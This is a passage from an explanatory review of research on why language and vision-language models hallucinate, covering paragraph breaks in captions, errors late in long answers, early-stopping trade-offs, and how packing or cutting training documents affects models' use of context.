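They then tried four other prompts, all written by GPT-4, asking for a description without breaks. The results varied with the wording, which would be unexpected if avoiding breaks were what mattered. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the other prompts gave error rates of 44 to 47%, compared with 39.40% for "in one paragraph". For InstructBLIP, "in a single, continuous text" lowered the rate from 48.44% to 30.46%, although the model's descriptions had few breaks to remove. Suppressing the newline as well made no further difference. These comparisons do not correct for length, which may account for much of the variation. An instruction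 also changes more than the paragraph breaks, so newline suppression is the cleaner test.

### Is a discourse convention responsible?

Even if a break causes errors, the reason might not be the change of subject that Han and colleagues assume. They did not measure how often the subject changes at breaks in the models' training text, and Hearst's readers saw a new topic at fewer than half of the breaks in magazine articles. Han and colleagues also did not check whether the captions changed subject after a break, which they could have done by comparing the vocabulary on each side.

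One alternative is that the models learned to make these errors from their fine-tuning examples. *Does Object Grounding Really Reduce Hallucination of Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) describes how GPT-4 wrote 23,000 long image descriptions for LLaVA's training from only short captions and lists of the objects in each picture, so it had to make up the other details. In *HalluciDoctor*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2023) used automatic image-recognition tools to check the larger set of 158,000 training examples that includes such descriptions. They found that 28.1% of the sentences named an object that was not in the image, and that another model, MiniGPT-4, hallucinated more after fine-tuning on these examples.

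If GPT-4 put the facts it had in the first paragraph and filled the second with guesses, a model trained on its descriptions would learn to do the same, even if ordinary text had taught it nothing about changing the subject. Yu and colleagues did not count errors by paragraph, so nobody knows whether GPT-4's descriptions follow this pattern. If the habit comes from a few sets of machine-written descriptions, developers can correct or replace them, but if it comes from the way people use paragraphs in general, every language model has probably been exposed to it in pretraining.

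Results from Fuyu-8B are some evidence that fine-tuning is not the only cause. Han and colleagues describe it as a model without instruction fine-tuning, yet its error rate was far higher after a paragraph break than before. Suppressing newlines lowered the error rate by 6 points at equal length.

A second alternative involves attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens when it computes the next one. *OPERA* (Huang, Dong et al., 2023) found that models often attend heavily to tokens that carry little meaning, such as full stops and quotation marks. It suggests that these tokens summarise the text so far. A model that relies on the summaries gives less weight to the image and may add whatever usually goes with the objects it has already mentioned, such as cars after a road. Many hallucinations began within ten tokens of such a summary token.

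Shukla and Kira (2026) report an even closer association in *SAGE*, where 88.4% of hallucination errors occurred within five tokens after a punctuation mark or a simple conjunction such as "and". They interpret these marks and conjunctions as boundaries where a model finishes one concept and starts another. If they are right, a paragraph break may have the same effect as a comma, only stronger.

However, commas, full stops and conjunctions are so common that many correct words also follow them closely. If every sixth token were one of these, 83% of all tokens would be within five tokens after one. The 88.4% figure would then be only slightly above chance. Shukla and Kira would need to compare it with the same figure for correctly named objects to show that boundaries are especially risky.

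In the insertion test, Han and colleagues added the break after a full stop the model had already written, so the full stop alone cannot explain the additional errors. But a newline might attract attention in the same way, and a model could then make more mistakes after a break without having learned anything about how writers use paragraphs.

### Other models and text without images

Han and colleagues say that they did not find the problem in some models, such as GPT-4, but they give no figures for it. GPT-4's training text must also have contained vast numbers of paragraphs, so if learning how people use paragraph breaks were enough to cause the errors, GPT-4 should make them too. It may interpret images more accurately, or its later training may have trained it to stop when it has nothing more to report. Han and colleagues leave open why GPT-4 differs and whether larger models overcome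 the problem.

Han and colleagues presented their results in 2024 at a workshop of ICLR, a machine learning conference. Their figures are for small models from 2023. No one appears to have published a replication since, successful or failed, or tested the effect on models from 2025 or 2026.

Newer models still invent objects. *Cure or Poison?* (2025) found a false object in 32.3% of the captions that Qwen2.5-VL, an open model from Alibaba, wrote for 500 MSCOCO photographs. The experiment did not vary the paragraph breaks, so it cannot show whether they contributed. Anyone who can control a current model's output token by token could easily repeat the insertion test on it.

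There is even less evidence for tasks that involve only text, such as summarising a document. The closest experiment, in *Paragraph Segmentation Revisited* (2025), asked language models to copy transcripts of talks, adding only paragraph breaks. Depending on the model, between 9% and 17% of the outputs did not match the original, even ignoring differences in spacing, punctuation and capital letters. The models may have changed the text because they were adding breaks, or they may have made mistakes because the text was long. To find out, the researchers would have had to ask the same models to copy the transcripts without adding breaks.

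## Why do unsupported details gather late in long answers?

Text late in an answer contains more errors, whether or not it follows a paragraph break. One main explanation is accumulation. A model bases each word partly on its own earlier words, so one mistake can lead to another, and the image or document may lose influence as the answer grows. The other main explanation, and the only one of the two that depends on discourse conventions, is exhaustion. Once the model has reported what the input supports, it can make the answer fuller without repeating itself only by adding details of its own.

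If errors appear because the model has run out of things to describe, they should appear earlier when it has less to describe. The accumulation explanation gives no reason to expect this, because the model has written no more text by that earlier point than it otherwise would have.

### Giving the model less to describe

In *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, Zheng, Qian and colleagues tested this with three open vision-language models, LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen-VL-Chat and MiniGPT-4. They first took descriptions of 500 MSCOCO photographs and scored each object by its relative position, which is its place in the text divided by the text's length. An object named at word 60 of an 80-word description scores 0.75. False objects tended to score higher than real ones. In a random pair of one false and one real object, the false one has the higher score about 71% of the time,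 compared with 50% by chance.

They then changed the input in two ways. In one test, they cropped each photograph to a central square with about a third of its original area. In the other, they added two sentences describing the photograph to the prompt and asked the model for other details. They had to label the cropped photographs by hand, so these tests used only 50 images. Both changes made false objects appear earlier in the answer.

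The added sentences also make the prompt longer, which might itself cause errors. Zheng and colleagues therefore ran another test in which every prompt had four sentences, and zero, one or two of them described the photograph. False objects appeared earlier when more of the sentences described the photograph.

These results favour exhaustion, but false objects can appear earlier without becoming more numerous. Suppose a model would normally name eight objects, the first six real and the last two false. The false ones have an average relative position of 7.5/8, or 0.94. If the prompt already covers the first four objects, the model names only the remaining four, and the same two false objects now average 3.5/4, or 0.88. They come earlier, as exhaustion predicts, because there are fewer real objects ahead of them.

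Each test also has a weakness. Cropping can cut objects in half and make them harder to recognise, which could cause mistakes anywhere in the answer. Asking the model for "other details" amounts to telling it not to repeat what it has read, so this test cannot show whether the model has learned to avoid repetition without being told to.

### Coherence and completeness

Zheng and colleagues propose that two pressures lead to the false objects. Coherence requires each sentence to fit the earlier ones without repeating them, and completeness requires the answer to be thorough and have a finished structure. Once the model has named everything it recognises, it can satisfy both only by guessing.

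To look for signs of the first pressure, Zheng and colleagues examined attention maps, which record how much weight the model gives to each part of the image as it writes a word. Attention concentrated on the right part of the image for real objects but was scattered for false ones. Two false objects in the same description also had more similar maps than two real ones. They interpret these patterns as a conflict between staying with the objects already described and moving on to new ones. But a false object has no place in the image, so its map would probably be scattered whatever caused the error.

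To test where false objects come from, researchers gave a model five different prompts for each image. Only about 30% of false mentions were of objects that appeared in just one of the five answers. If errors were random slips that built up as the text grew, they should vary more from one answer to the next.

The 30% is a share of mentions, not of distinct objects. If a false chair appears in four answers and a false cup in one, the cup accounts for 20% of the mentions but half of the objects. The other 70% of mentions come from objects that appeared in two to five answers each, which is 14 to 35 distinct objects per 100 mentions overall. Roughly 46 to 68% of distinct false objects therefore appeared only once. False objects do recur, but a few persistent ones account for much of the repetition.

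The model probably adds those objects because it associates them with the scene, as with a chair in a room with a table, or because it misreads something in the photograph every time. A convention of completeness could explain why the model adds another object, but not why it adds a chair in particular.

### Provoking false objects to remove them

Zheng and colleagues used these ideas to build HalTrapper, a method that prompts a model to invent objects and then makes those objects less likely in the real answer. When the model finishes a description, HalTrapper replaces the end marker with "There is also" to make it name one more object. That object is probably false, so HalTrapper flags any object earlier in the description with a similar attention map as possibly invented. HalTrapper also prompts the model to suggest what lies outside the frame in eight directions and to give reasons. It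 flags objects that the model suggests often but rarely cites as visible in the picture.

The model then writes the description again. At each step, the software computes the logits twice, once normally and once with the list of suspects inserted after the image, and combines them:

corrected logit = 2 × normal logit − logit with the suspects listed

If listing "cup" raises its logit from 3 to 5, the corrected logit is 2 × 3 − 5 = 1. A word whose logit stays at 3 has a corrected logit of 3.

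The attention test identified false objects better than position did. For LLaVA, it ranked a false object as more suspect than a real one in 82.3% of pairs, compared with 70.7% for position. It scored about 76% on the other two models. The imagination test scored higher on Qwen-VL-Chat (81.3%) but much lower on MiniGPT-4 (60.5%).

With greedy decoding, HalTrapper reduced the share of captions that mentioned an object that wasn't in the image from 52.2% to 41.6% for LLaVA, from 39.6% to 28.6% for MiniGPT-4 and from 43.4% to 38.6% for Qwen-VL-Chat. LLaVA's captions stayed the same length and mentioned almost as many of the real objects. On AMBER, another test of image descriptions, HalTrapper also reduced the share of answers with a hallucination for two newer models, from 50.3% to 46.1% for Qwen2-VL and from 37.5% to 32.7% for Janus-Pro-7B.

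A long description can therefore contain fewer false objects without becoming shorter, so length alone doesn't determine the error rate. But suppressing suspicious objects should reduce errors regardless of why the model named them, so the improvement is not much evidence for the two pressures.

In one sample description, LLaVA first described a museum clock and the signs around it, then began a second paragraph with a chair and a bottle. HalTrapper flagged both. The new description left them out but still had a second paragraph, in which the model guessed that the signs gave visitors information about the exhibit. The pressure to write more seems to have remained, and the model responded with a kind of guess that CHAIR doesn't count.

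### Does the image lose influence?

Accumulation would be more plausible if the image had less effect on later words. *NoLan* (Ren, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared LLaVA-1.5-7B's next-token probabilities with and without the image, using KL divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. The divergence fell from 1.36 at the first token to 0.42 at the thirteenth, so the image had less effect as the answer went on.

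However, the measurement covers only 13 tokens, or about one sentence, while LLaVA's detailed descriptions run to about 100 words. It therefore ends long before the part where false objects gather. The decline was also uneven: the divergence dropped to 0.53 at the second token, rose to 0.97 at the third and was still 0.66 at the eighth. Some of this probably comes from words such as "of", which hardly depend on the image. The results come from one model and only 24 images with 60 questions.

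Even if the image's influence declined steadily over a whole description, this could be because the image is further back in the context or because the model has already described what it recognises there.

### Biographies

Researchers have found a similar pattern in text without images. In *Know When To Stop*, Spataru, Hambro and colleagues (2024) had Meta's 2023 model Llama 2 70B write 500 Wikipedia-style biographies. A program split each biography into single facts and checked them against Wikipedia. These experiments measure whether a statement is true, not whether an input supports it, so the model's knowledge can run out.

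They defined a drift score to measure how neatly a text divides into correct facts followed by wrong ones. It tries every place k at which the list of facts could be split, apart from those too near the ends, and takes the best:

drift score = max over k of ½ × (share of the first k facts that are correct + share of the remaining facts that are wrong)

If only the first four and the seventh of eight facts are correct, the best split is after the fourth, and the score is ½ × (1 + 0.75) = 0.875. Llama 2's biographies averaged 0.78.

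Choosing the best split inflates that score. Eight facts that are alternately right and wrong would score 0.79 if the split could come after the first fact. Spataru and colleagues reduced this problem by requiring a minimum number of facts on each side of the split and comparing each biography with random reorderings of its facts. They found statistically significant drift in more than 40% of the biographies, so the pattern is common but less general than the average score suggests.

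The drift often began early. In 37% of the biographies, the best split came within the first tenth of the facts, and a text's length did not correlate with its drift. Neither result would be expected if errors simply built up with length. But a model that knows only someone's name and occupation will run out of reliable facts almost immediately.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, tested the explanations separately. They asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people at five lengths. The share of correct facts fell from about 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at 500.

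To see whether errors spread, researchers changed a fact in the first sentence, such as Harrison Ford's date of birth, and let the model continue. The share of correct facts fell only from 92.0% to 91.5% in the second sentence, and rose slightly across all the remaining text. When the researchers increased the amount of text before a 200-word section on the person's career from 100 to about 400 words, the section's accuracy fell by only 0.24 percentage points.

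To test for exhaustion, where a model runs out of facts it knows well, researchers compared 400-word answers on a single topic with 400-word answers split between two topics. Each topic contributed the same number of words to both sides of the comparison. Splitting the answers raised the share of correct facts by 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points. For early life and personal life, it rose from 82.5% to 85.4%. The total length was the same, so the most likely reason is that the model could stay with what it knew best about each topic.

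This is the clearest comparison of the two explanations, although it covers only one model. The prompt set the number of words, so the comparison shows what happens when a model has to fill a given length, but not why a model would write that much when no length is required.

Errors do spread in other tasks. In *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) tested models on tasks such as multiplying matrices and writing code. Each task has a single correct answer made up of many items, so a model cannot run out of correct content to write. Earlier mistakes in an answer made later ones more likely. Accuracy across the whole earlier answer, rather than just the latest items, mattered most. Accuracy also fell as answers grew longer, but only up to a limit.

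These findings may be compatible with Zhao and colleagues' results, since they altered only one sentence and left the rest of the context mostly correct. So accumulation does occur, but exhaustion explains more of the errors in open-ended descriptions of a single subject.

### Long summaries

Summaries test grounding more closely because they can be checked against a source document. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (Yang, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on summarising Wikipedia articles of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. The study divided each summary into five equal parts and scored each part from 0 to 1 for how well the article supported its facts. For three of the models, including Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o mini, the last part usually scored lowest, and the drop was greater in longer summaries. Mistral 7B showed no consistent drop.

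They also tried several remedies with articles of 7,000 tokens. The table shows the average support for each part of Llama's summaries.

| Method | First fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summary | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Summarise sections separately, then merge | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Decoding that gives the article more weight | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.64 |

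Summarising the article in sections removed most of the drop in quality towards the end. Giving the article more weight during decoding improved every part of the summary except the last. If the ending were poor only because the model's prior outweighed the article, the extra weight should have improved it too.

The simple explanation that the model ran out of source material doesn't fit these summaries well, because they ran to between 1,400 and 1,750 words and the 7,000-token article still had plenty left to cover. The model may have run out of main points, or it may have written a general conclusion because a summary is expected to have one. Yang and colleagues did not report what kinds of statement the last part contained. Their scoring also compared each fact with one piece of the article at a time, so it might give a low score to a concluding sentence that correctly combines several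 pieces.

Another proposed explanation is that most of the models gave more attention to their own text and less to the article as they wrote more. Mistral's attention changed little, and its summaries didn't get worse at the end. This contrast is suggestive, but it rests on only a few models. Summaries written by people became less faithful in the middle and recovered by the end, so a summary's ending doesn't have to be less faithful.

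### How a model learns when to stop

In *Less is More*, Yue, Zhang and Jin (2024) studied what makes LLaVA-1.5-7B more or less likely to write its end marker and stop. They looked at the end of each sentence in existing descriptions, where the model could reasonably stop. Adding noise to the image made the end marker more likely. Placing a second image beside the first, or hiding the first 30 tokens of the description, made it less likely. The text was the same length each time, so the model was responding to how much of the image the text had covered.

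LLaVA therefore has some ability to stop when it has nothing left to report. Yue and colleagues argue that fine-tuning weakens this ability because the training descriptions contain small details that the model cannot make out. Suppose the model has described everything it can recognise and gives the end marker a probability of 0.4 and the word "The" a probability of 0.3. If the training description continues with "The", ordinary training makes "The" more likely and the end marker less likely. Over many examples, the model learns to keep writing after it has described everything it can recognise.

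The remedy leaves the end marker out of the calculation wherever the training description continues. The probability of "The" becomes 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, and training no longer lowers the end marker's probability. Where the description ends, training works as usual. After further training with this change on 23,000 detailed descriptions, LLaVA's captions were about a fifth shorter. The share of captions with a false object fell from 50.0% to 40.2%, while the share of real objects that the captions mentioned fell only from 77.1% to 75.7%.

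LLaVA-1.5 helps to show whether models learn completeness as a norm from examples or because training rewards long answers. It learned from examples, without preference training (training on pairs of better and worse answers), so a direct reward for length cannot explain its behaviour. It learned how long and full a "detailed description" should be largely from descriptions written by GPT-4, so its norm is little evidence of how people describe pictures. GPT-4 did have preference training, and may have passed on a habit of writing at length.

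The biographies also suggest that correct facts can come first and wrong ones later without any reward for long answers. The original Llama 2 70B, which had only pretraining, had a drift score of 0.78, nearly the same as the 0.77 for the chat version, which also had preference training.

Such a reward could still make the problem worse in chat models. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier research in which language models acting as judges preferred longer answers, and developers often use such judges to choose the better answer in a pair. Nobody seems to have measured how much this adds to unsupported content. An experiment could train copies of a model on equally accurate answers of different lengths, with and without preference training, and compare what they write after they have covered what the input supports. Until then, the examples used in fine-tuning are the best-supported source of the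 pressure in image descriptions. A user's request for 400 words or for a description "in detail" also calls for completeness, whatever the model has learned.

### What stopping early costs

If errors come late, the simplest remedy is to stop sooner. Spataru and colleagues compared several ways of doing this with Llama 2's biographies.

| When the biography ends | Facts per biography | Share that are correct | Correct facts kept |
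|---|---|---|---|
| At the usual length limit | 43.9 | 44.6% | 100% |
| End marker is among the 5 likeliest tokens | 14.5 | 58.0% | 42.7% |
| End marker is among the 10 likeliest tokens | 5.4 | 70.3% | 18.9% |
| Repeated attempts begin to disagree | 13.4 | 67.6% | 46.3% |
| At the best split between right and wrong facts | 10 | 81.7% | 41.8% |

The last row is a theoretical limit, because finding the best split requires knowing which facts are wrong. Even stopping at that split removed 58% of the correct facts along with 92% of the wrong ones. Many correct facts come after the drift begins, and no stopping rule can keep them without keeping some of the errors around them.

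The best practical rule was to have the model write several biographies of the same person and stop when a sentence no longer matched the other versions well. This rule kept slightly more correct facts than the one based on the five most likely tokens, and a much larger share of what it kept was correct, but it needed over ten times as much computation. Stopping early may suit medical advice, where a false statement can do more harm than a missing one, but it is much less suitable for a reader who needs a full account.

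Some newer methods instead try to prevent answers from ending too soon. The method in *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (2026) blocks the end marker and common closing phrases until the text reaches the requested length, and can make a newline more likely so that the text continues. This could be useful for a story or a long plan, but in a report on a short document it would prevent the model from stopping when the supported content runs out.

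*Only Say What You Know* (2026) offers an alternative to cutting an answer off at a fixed point. The model explores the question in reasoning steps, estimates how reliable each step is, and includes only the reliable content in its final answer. Unlike a fixed cutoff, this method can remove an early error and keep a correct detail that comes late.

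## Does the way training documents are cut and joined teach models to ignore what came before?

Software decides where each training example begins and ends. During pretraining, a model processes sequences of a fixed length, such as 2,048 or 8,192 tokens, but documents vary in length. Developers commonly join documents end to end, with a marker after each one, and cut the result into equal sequences. Giving each document its own sequence and filling the rest with padding (tokens that carry no information) would waste a lot of computation.

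Cutting and joining training documents creates boundaries that no author wrote. Where two documents join, a recipe may follow a piece of software, so the earlier text doesn't help the model predict the later text. Where a cut falls inside a document, the model may have to predict a statement without seeing what supports it. *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (Freeburg, 2026) reports that *Moby-Dick* becomes 35 fragments at 8,192 tokens per sequence.

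Joining documents could teach a model that earlier text is often irrelevant, and cutting them could teach it that stating details without support is normal. Researchers can test this more directly than the effect of paragraph breaks, because they can cut and join the same documents differently and train a new model.

### What a cut takes away

Ding, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Fewer Truncations Improve Language Modeling*, give the example of an article about an earthquake on Monday at 7 a.m., followed by a summary that mentions "Monday morning". If a cut separates the article's opening from the summary, the model must predict "Monday morning" although nothing earlier in its sequence mentions the day. Training then rewards it for naming a day without support. The same problem occurs in code when a cut separates the definition of a name, such as "config", from its later use. Ding and colleagues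 argue that a model trained on many such fragments becomes more likely to disregard the context, even when the context contains the answer.

A simple random process illustrates the argument. The first token is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Each later token equals the first with probability p and otherwise takes the opposite value. Model A is trained on complete sequences, while model B's training data never includes a first token together with the tokens that follow it. Both have unlimited data.

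Suppose that p is 0.9 and that both models now receive a first token of 1. Model A correctly gives another 1 a probability of 0.9. Model B has learned only from fragments, so it treats the 1 as a copy of a missing token. That missing token would be 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1, so model B gives another 1 a probability of

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

The loss is the average surprisal of the token that actually comes next, here in nats, which use natural logarithms:

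loss of model A = −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 ≈ 0.325

loss of model B = −0.9 ln 0.82 − 0.1 ln 0.18 ≈ 0.350

The difference is clearer if the first two tokens are 1 and 0. Model A still gives a probability of 0.9 that the next token is 1, because only the first token matters. Model B treats the two tokens as equally good copies, so it gives each value a probability of 0.5. As more tokens arrive, model B can infer the missing token and the gap between the models closes, but more slowly when p is lower.

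Model B gives too little weight to the one decisive token, which is a milder fault than ignoring the context. A real model also sees many whole documents, and the marker before a new document could help it tell a beginning from a fragment. The process therefore shows how cuts could do harm, but not how much they do in practice.

### Packing documents whole

Ding and colleagues avoid unnecessary cuts with a method called best-fit packing. It cuts only documents too long for one sequence, then sorts all the pieces from longest to shortest. Each piece goes into the sequence where it leaves the least space, or into a new sequence if it fits nowhere.

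In their example, a sequence holds 8 tokens and the documents have 14, 7, 5, 2 and 3. The method has to cut the longest document into pieces of 8 and 6. It then packs the pieces in this order:

| Length of piece | Goes into | Space left there |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Sequence 1 | 0 |
| 7 | Sequence 2 | 1 |
| 6 | Sequence 3 | 2 |
| 5 | Sequence 4 | 3 |
| 3 | Sequence 4 | 0 |
| 2 | Sequence 3 | 0 |

Only one document is split, and one token of padding is needed. Joining the documents in their original order and cutting every 8 tokens also takes four sequences, but it splits three of the five documents.

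Packing a collection of about a billion documents took three hours on a single processor thread and produced only 0.0024% more sequences of 2,048 tokens than joining and cutting. The overhead is small because most web documents are short and fit easily into the gaps.

Ding and colleagues trained pairs of models on the same kind of data, one with each method. The text models had 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and the code models had 7 billion. In two of the tests, the input conflicts with something the model has probably learned. NQ-Swap replaces the answer in a passage with a different name, so the passage might place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and an answer is correct if it follows the passage. MemoTrap instructs the model to depart from a memorised phrase, for example by ending a well-known proverb with an unusual word. The table gives results for sequences of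 2,048 tokens.

| Measure | Joined and cut | Best-fit packing |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on NQ-Swap | 45.62% | 51.03% |
| Correct on MemoTrap | 35.58% | 41.56% |
| Correct on SQuAD, questions about an unaltered passage | 53.86% | 61.61% |
| Correct on TriviaQA, general knowledge without a passage | 57.01% | 57.20% |
| Answers with an undefined name on MBPP, a set of programming problems | 9.52% | 3.97% |
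| Sentences per summary when the prompt asked for three | 4.89 | 3.13 |

With sequences of 8,192 tokens, the improvement on NQ-Swap was smaller, from 47.07% to 50.04%. That fits the explanation, because longer sequences need fewer cuts.

The result for undefined names is the strongest evidence. Programs that have been cut contain names without definitions, and the model trained on fewer of these names produced fewer of its own. Software can detect this error exactly, whereas measures of faithfulness in ordinary prose are less reliable. Better general programming skill probably doesn't explain the whole change, because the share of MBPP problems solved at the first attempt rose only from 22.60% to 23.48% while the errors fell by more than half.

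The shorter summaries suggest another reason why models write too much. Yue and colleagues found that overly detailed training descriptions can teach a model to continue when it should stop. Cutting documents may have a similar effect, because a model can learn how long a text should be only if it sees the beginning and the end together. Ding and colleagues did not test this explanation. An automatic measure of faithfulness also rose for these summaries, from 32.77% to 39.55%, but their shorter length may have left less room for the errors that accumulate toward the end of a text.

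On XSUM, a collection of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, packing made no clear difference to hallucination. An automatic checker found no hallucination in 86.20% of the ordinary model's summaries and 85.57% of the packed model's, a gap small enough to be chance. This may be partly because a single sentence leaves little room to ramble. The example summaries may also have played a part. Maynez and colleagues found that the human summaries of BBC articles often contain information missing from the article, and the prompts in this test included five example summaries, which may have led both models to make similar additions. If so, keeping the pretraining documents whole would do little to prevent them.

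### Separating the cuts from the joins

When training the packed models, Ding and colleagues also masked attention between documents, which prevented the models from drawing on other documents in the same sequence. They did not use this mask for the ordinary models. To separate the effect of the mask from that of packing, they trained another text model on joined and cut documents with the mask.

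| Training | Average of NQ-Swap and MemoTrap | Reading comprehension | Match with human summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joined and cut | 40.60% | 46.71% | 12.16 |
| Joined and cut, with mask | 42.41% | 47.92% | 11.79 |
| Best-fit packing, with mask | 46.30% | 48.92% | 13.14 |

(The last column is ROUGE-2, which measures how many pairs of neighbouring words a summary shares with a human one.)

About two-thirds of the improvement on NQ-Swap and MemoTrap came from avoiding cuts, and the mask alone made the summaries slightly worse. Ding and colleagues did not repeat this comparison for code, so the mask may explain some of the drop in undefined names.

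For their models, then, missing supporting text seems to have mattered more than having irrelevant documents in the same training sequence. Developers can mask an irrelevant document, but they can also replace it with a relevant one.

### Putting related documents together

*In-Context Pretraining* (Shi, Min and colleagues, 2023) reordered training documents so that related ones shared a sequence. In its example, one document states that the World Cup never awarded more than $10 million before 2022, and the next says that FIFA set the prize money for 2022 at $42 million. A model that has read both statements can predict that the second document will go on to call this the highest so far.

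Their method turns each document into a list of numbers that represents its subject, and uses these lists to find the ten documents most similar to it. It removes near-duplicates and links each remaining document to its neighbours. It then has to find a route through all the documents that visits each one once and passes between similar ones as often as possible. This is a version of the travelling salesman problem, which is too hard to solve exactly for millions of documents, so the method takes a shortcut:

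1. Start with the unvisited document that has the fewest links.
2. Move to its most similar unvisited neighbour, and repeat.
3. When no unvisited neighbour remains, jump to another document with few links.

Suppose document A is linked only to B (similarity 0.9), B is also linked to C (0.8) and D (0.7), and C is linked to D (0.6). The method starts at A and continues to B, C and D, so every document follows a related one. If it had started at B, it would have moved to A, which has no other links, and the next document would have been unrelated to A. Starting with documents that have few links avoids many of these dead ends.

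The software then joins the documents in this order and cuts the result every 8,192 tokens, so documents can still be split. Shi and colleagues trained models with 0.3, 0.7, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on 306 billion tokens. They compared their method with random order and with a simpler method that places each document beside its nearest neighbours, which can repeat popular documents many times. The table shows percentages of correct answers.

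| Order of documents | Reading comprehension | NQ-Swap | MemoTrap | TriviaQA without a passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 37.6 | 39.6 | 48.4 | 49.3 |
| Nearest neighbours, with repeats | 36.0 | 42.1 | 54.3 | 40.2 |
| Related, each document once | 43.2 | 45.8 | 56.2 | 48.0 |

The model trained with repeats makes these scores harder to interpret. It was slightly worse at reading comprehension than the random-order model and recalled far fewer facts, yet it did better on both NQ-Swap and MemoTrap. A model can apparently do better on these tests just because it has memorized less that conflicts with the input.

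Shi and colleagues suggest that their method also makes a model memorise less, but the model's TriviaQA score fell by only 1.3 points while its reading comprehension score rose by 5.6. Better use of the passage therefore probably explains most of the improvement. Weaker memory is even less likely to explain the results of Ding and colleagues, whose packed model answered as many TriviaQA questions correctly as the ordinary one.

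Joined documents can also be too similar. When Shi and colleagues left near-duplicates in the data, the perplexity of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia rose from 7.3 to 8.3, slightly worse than with random order. They suggest that a model may just copy from the earlier document, which makes training unstable.

### Do models ignore an irrelevant document?

Zhao, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training*, joined two random documents with an end marker between them and measured how much attention the model gave to the first while it processed the second. Even after 256 tokens of the second document, between 45% and 52% of the attention still went to the first. If joins taught models to ignore what came before, we would expect the model to disregard the unrelated first document easily.

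This suggests that the models had not learned to disregard earlier text enough, even though a marker showed where it stopped being relevant. But the attention a token receives doesn't establish how much it influences the output. Huang and colleagues found that models often attend heavily to tokens with little meaning, and some of the attention in this test may have gone to such tokens in the first document.

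The effect on performance is better evidence. Zhao and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on the same documents, arranged in four ways. With sequences of 8,192 tokens, perplexity was 9.07 when unrelated documents shared a sequence, 8.85 when the documents came from the same source, 8.29 when they had similar content, and 8.08 when a mask separated them. This comparison somewhat favours the mask, because the researchers scored each test document by itself, which matches how the masked model was trained.

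The masked model also did better on other tests. It averaged 33.2% on questions with passages, compared with 29.6% for the model trained on unrelated documents. It answered more questions from memory too, 11.0% against 8.0%, so remembering less doesn't explain its better use of passages. Masking slowed training by 4%.

The benefit isn't always so large. *KORMo* (2025), which describes an open Korean-English model, reports an average benchmark score of 44.48% with the mask and 43.38% without it. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that a mask made little difference in standard pretraining but mattered for very long sequences. The mask may matter more for diffusion language models, which fill in missing tokens using the text on both sides, so an unrelated document can interfere from either direction. *LLaDA2.0* (2025) describes the mask as more fundamental than the other training techniques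 its developers tried.

Hiding the other documents in a training sequence from a model can also remove useful context. In *Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities*, Prato, Sodhani and colleagues (2025) trained existing models further on Wikipedia articles, then tested them on questions that require facts from several articles, without showing them the articles again. Google's small Gemma 2 2B model answered 58.6% correctly after training with one article per sequence, and 63.7% with two related articles packed into each sequence. It scored 61.2% when a mask kept it from using one article while reading the other. With larger training batches, packing had almost no advantage.

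However, the pairs had to change during training. When the same two articles always appeared together, the model recalled the wrong content for 32.9% of the articles whose titles it got right, compared with 11.1% when the pairs changed in each round. If an article's neighbour is fixed, the model seems to depend partly on that neighbour to remember the article.

These experiments give little reason to think joining documents teaches models a general habit of ignoring the context. Unrelated documents distract a model, but it can learn to connect information from related ones.

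### A weaker habit or better reading

These studies changed their models' training text, whereas Han and colleagues inserted paragraph breaks into the output of trained models.

But an author who changes the subject at a paragraph break usually keeps some connection with the earlier text, while randomly joined documents have none. The end marker between documents also lets a model treat a join differently from a paragraph break. A cut leaves no mark in the text, so it cannot act as a cue the way a paragraph break can, although it can make unsupported statements seem normal.

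The improved scores also don't show that any habit weakened. A model can follow an altered passage more often because its prior has weakened or because the passage influences it more, and none of these studies measured the two separately. Ding and colleagues found a larger improvement on SQuAD, where the passage is unaltered, than on NQ-Swap, where it conflicts with what the model may remember. One would expect this if the model had become better at using passages in general.

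Undefined names are harder to explain this way, because the training fragments contained the same fault as the output. Ding and colleagues report only the total, but knowing which names were undefined would help identify the cause. The model was probably imitating fragments that had lost their opening lines if it mostly used software libraries without loading them first, but it was probably using the prompt badly if it mostly got wrong names that the prompt had defined.

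Ding, Shi and Zhao all trained base models, which have had only pretraining, while most people use models that have been trained further. Shi and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning reduces the benefit of their method. After fine-tuning on tasks with long documents, their models averaged 34.1 when pretrained on related documents and 32.5 when pretrained on documents in random order, a smaller gap than in reading comprehension without fine-tuning.

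One experiment that no one seems to have tried would connect this research to paragraph breaks. Researchers could have a pair of models like those of Ding and colleagues summarise the same documents, and insert a paragraph break halfway through each summary. If cuts had taught the ordinary model to write unsupported text after a boundary, the break should add more errors to its summaries than to the packed model's.

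### What developers do now

Some developers have adopted these methods, but joining and cutting remains common. The Chinese company DeepSeek packed documents without a mask for its V3 model, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). For V4, it packs them to minimize cuts, citing Ding and colleagues, and also uses a mask, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the developers of this open model still join and cut documents for most of the training. They switch to best-fit packing and a mask only when they extend the model to longer texts, where best-fit packing substantially improved the results.

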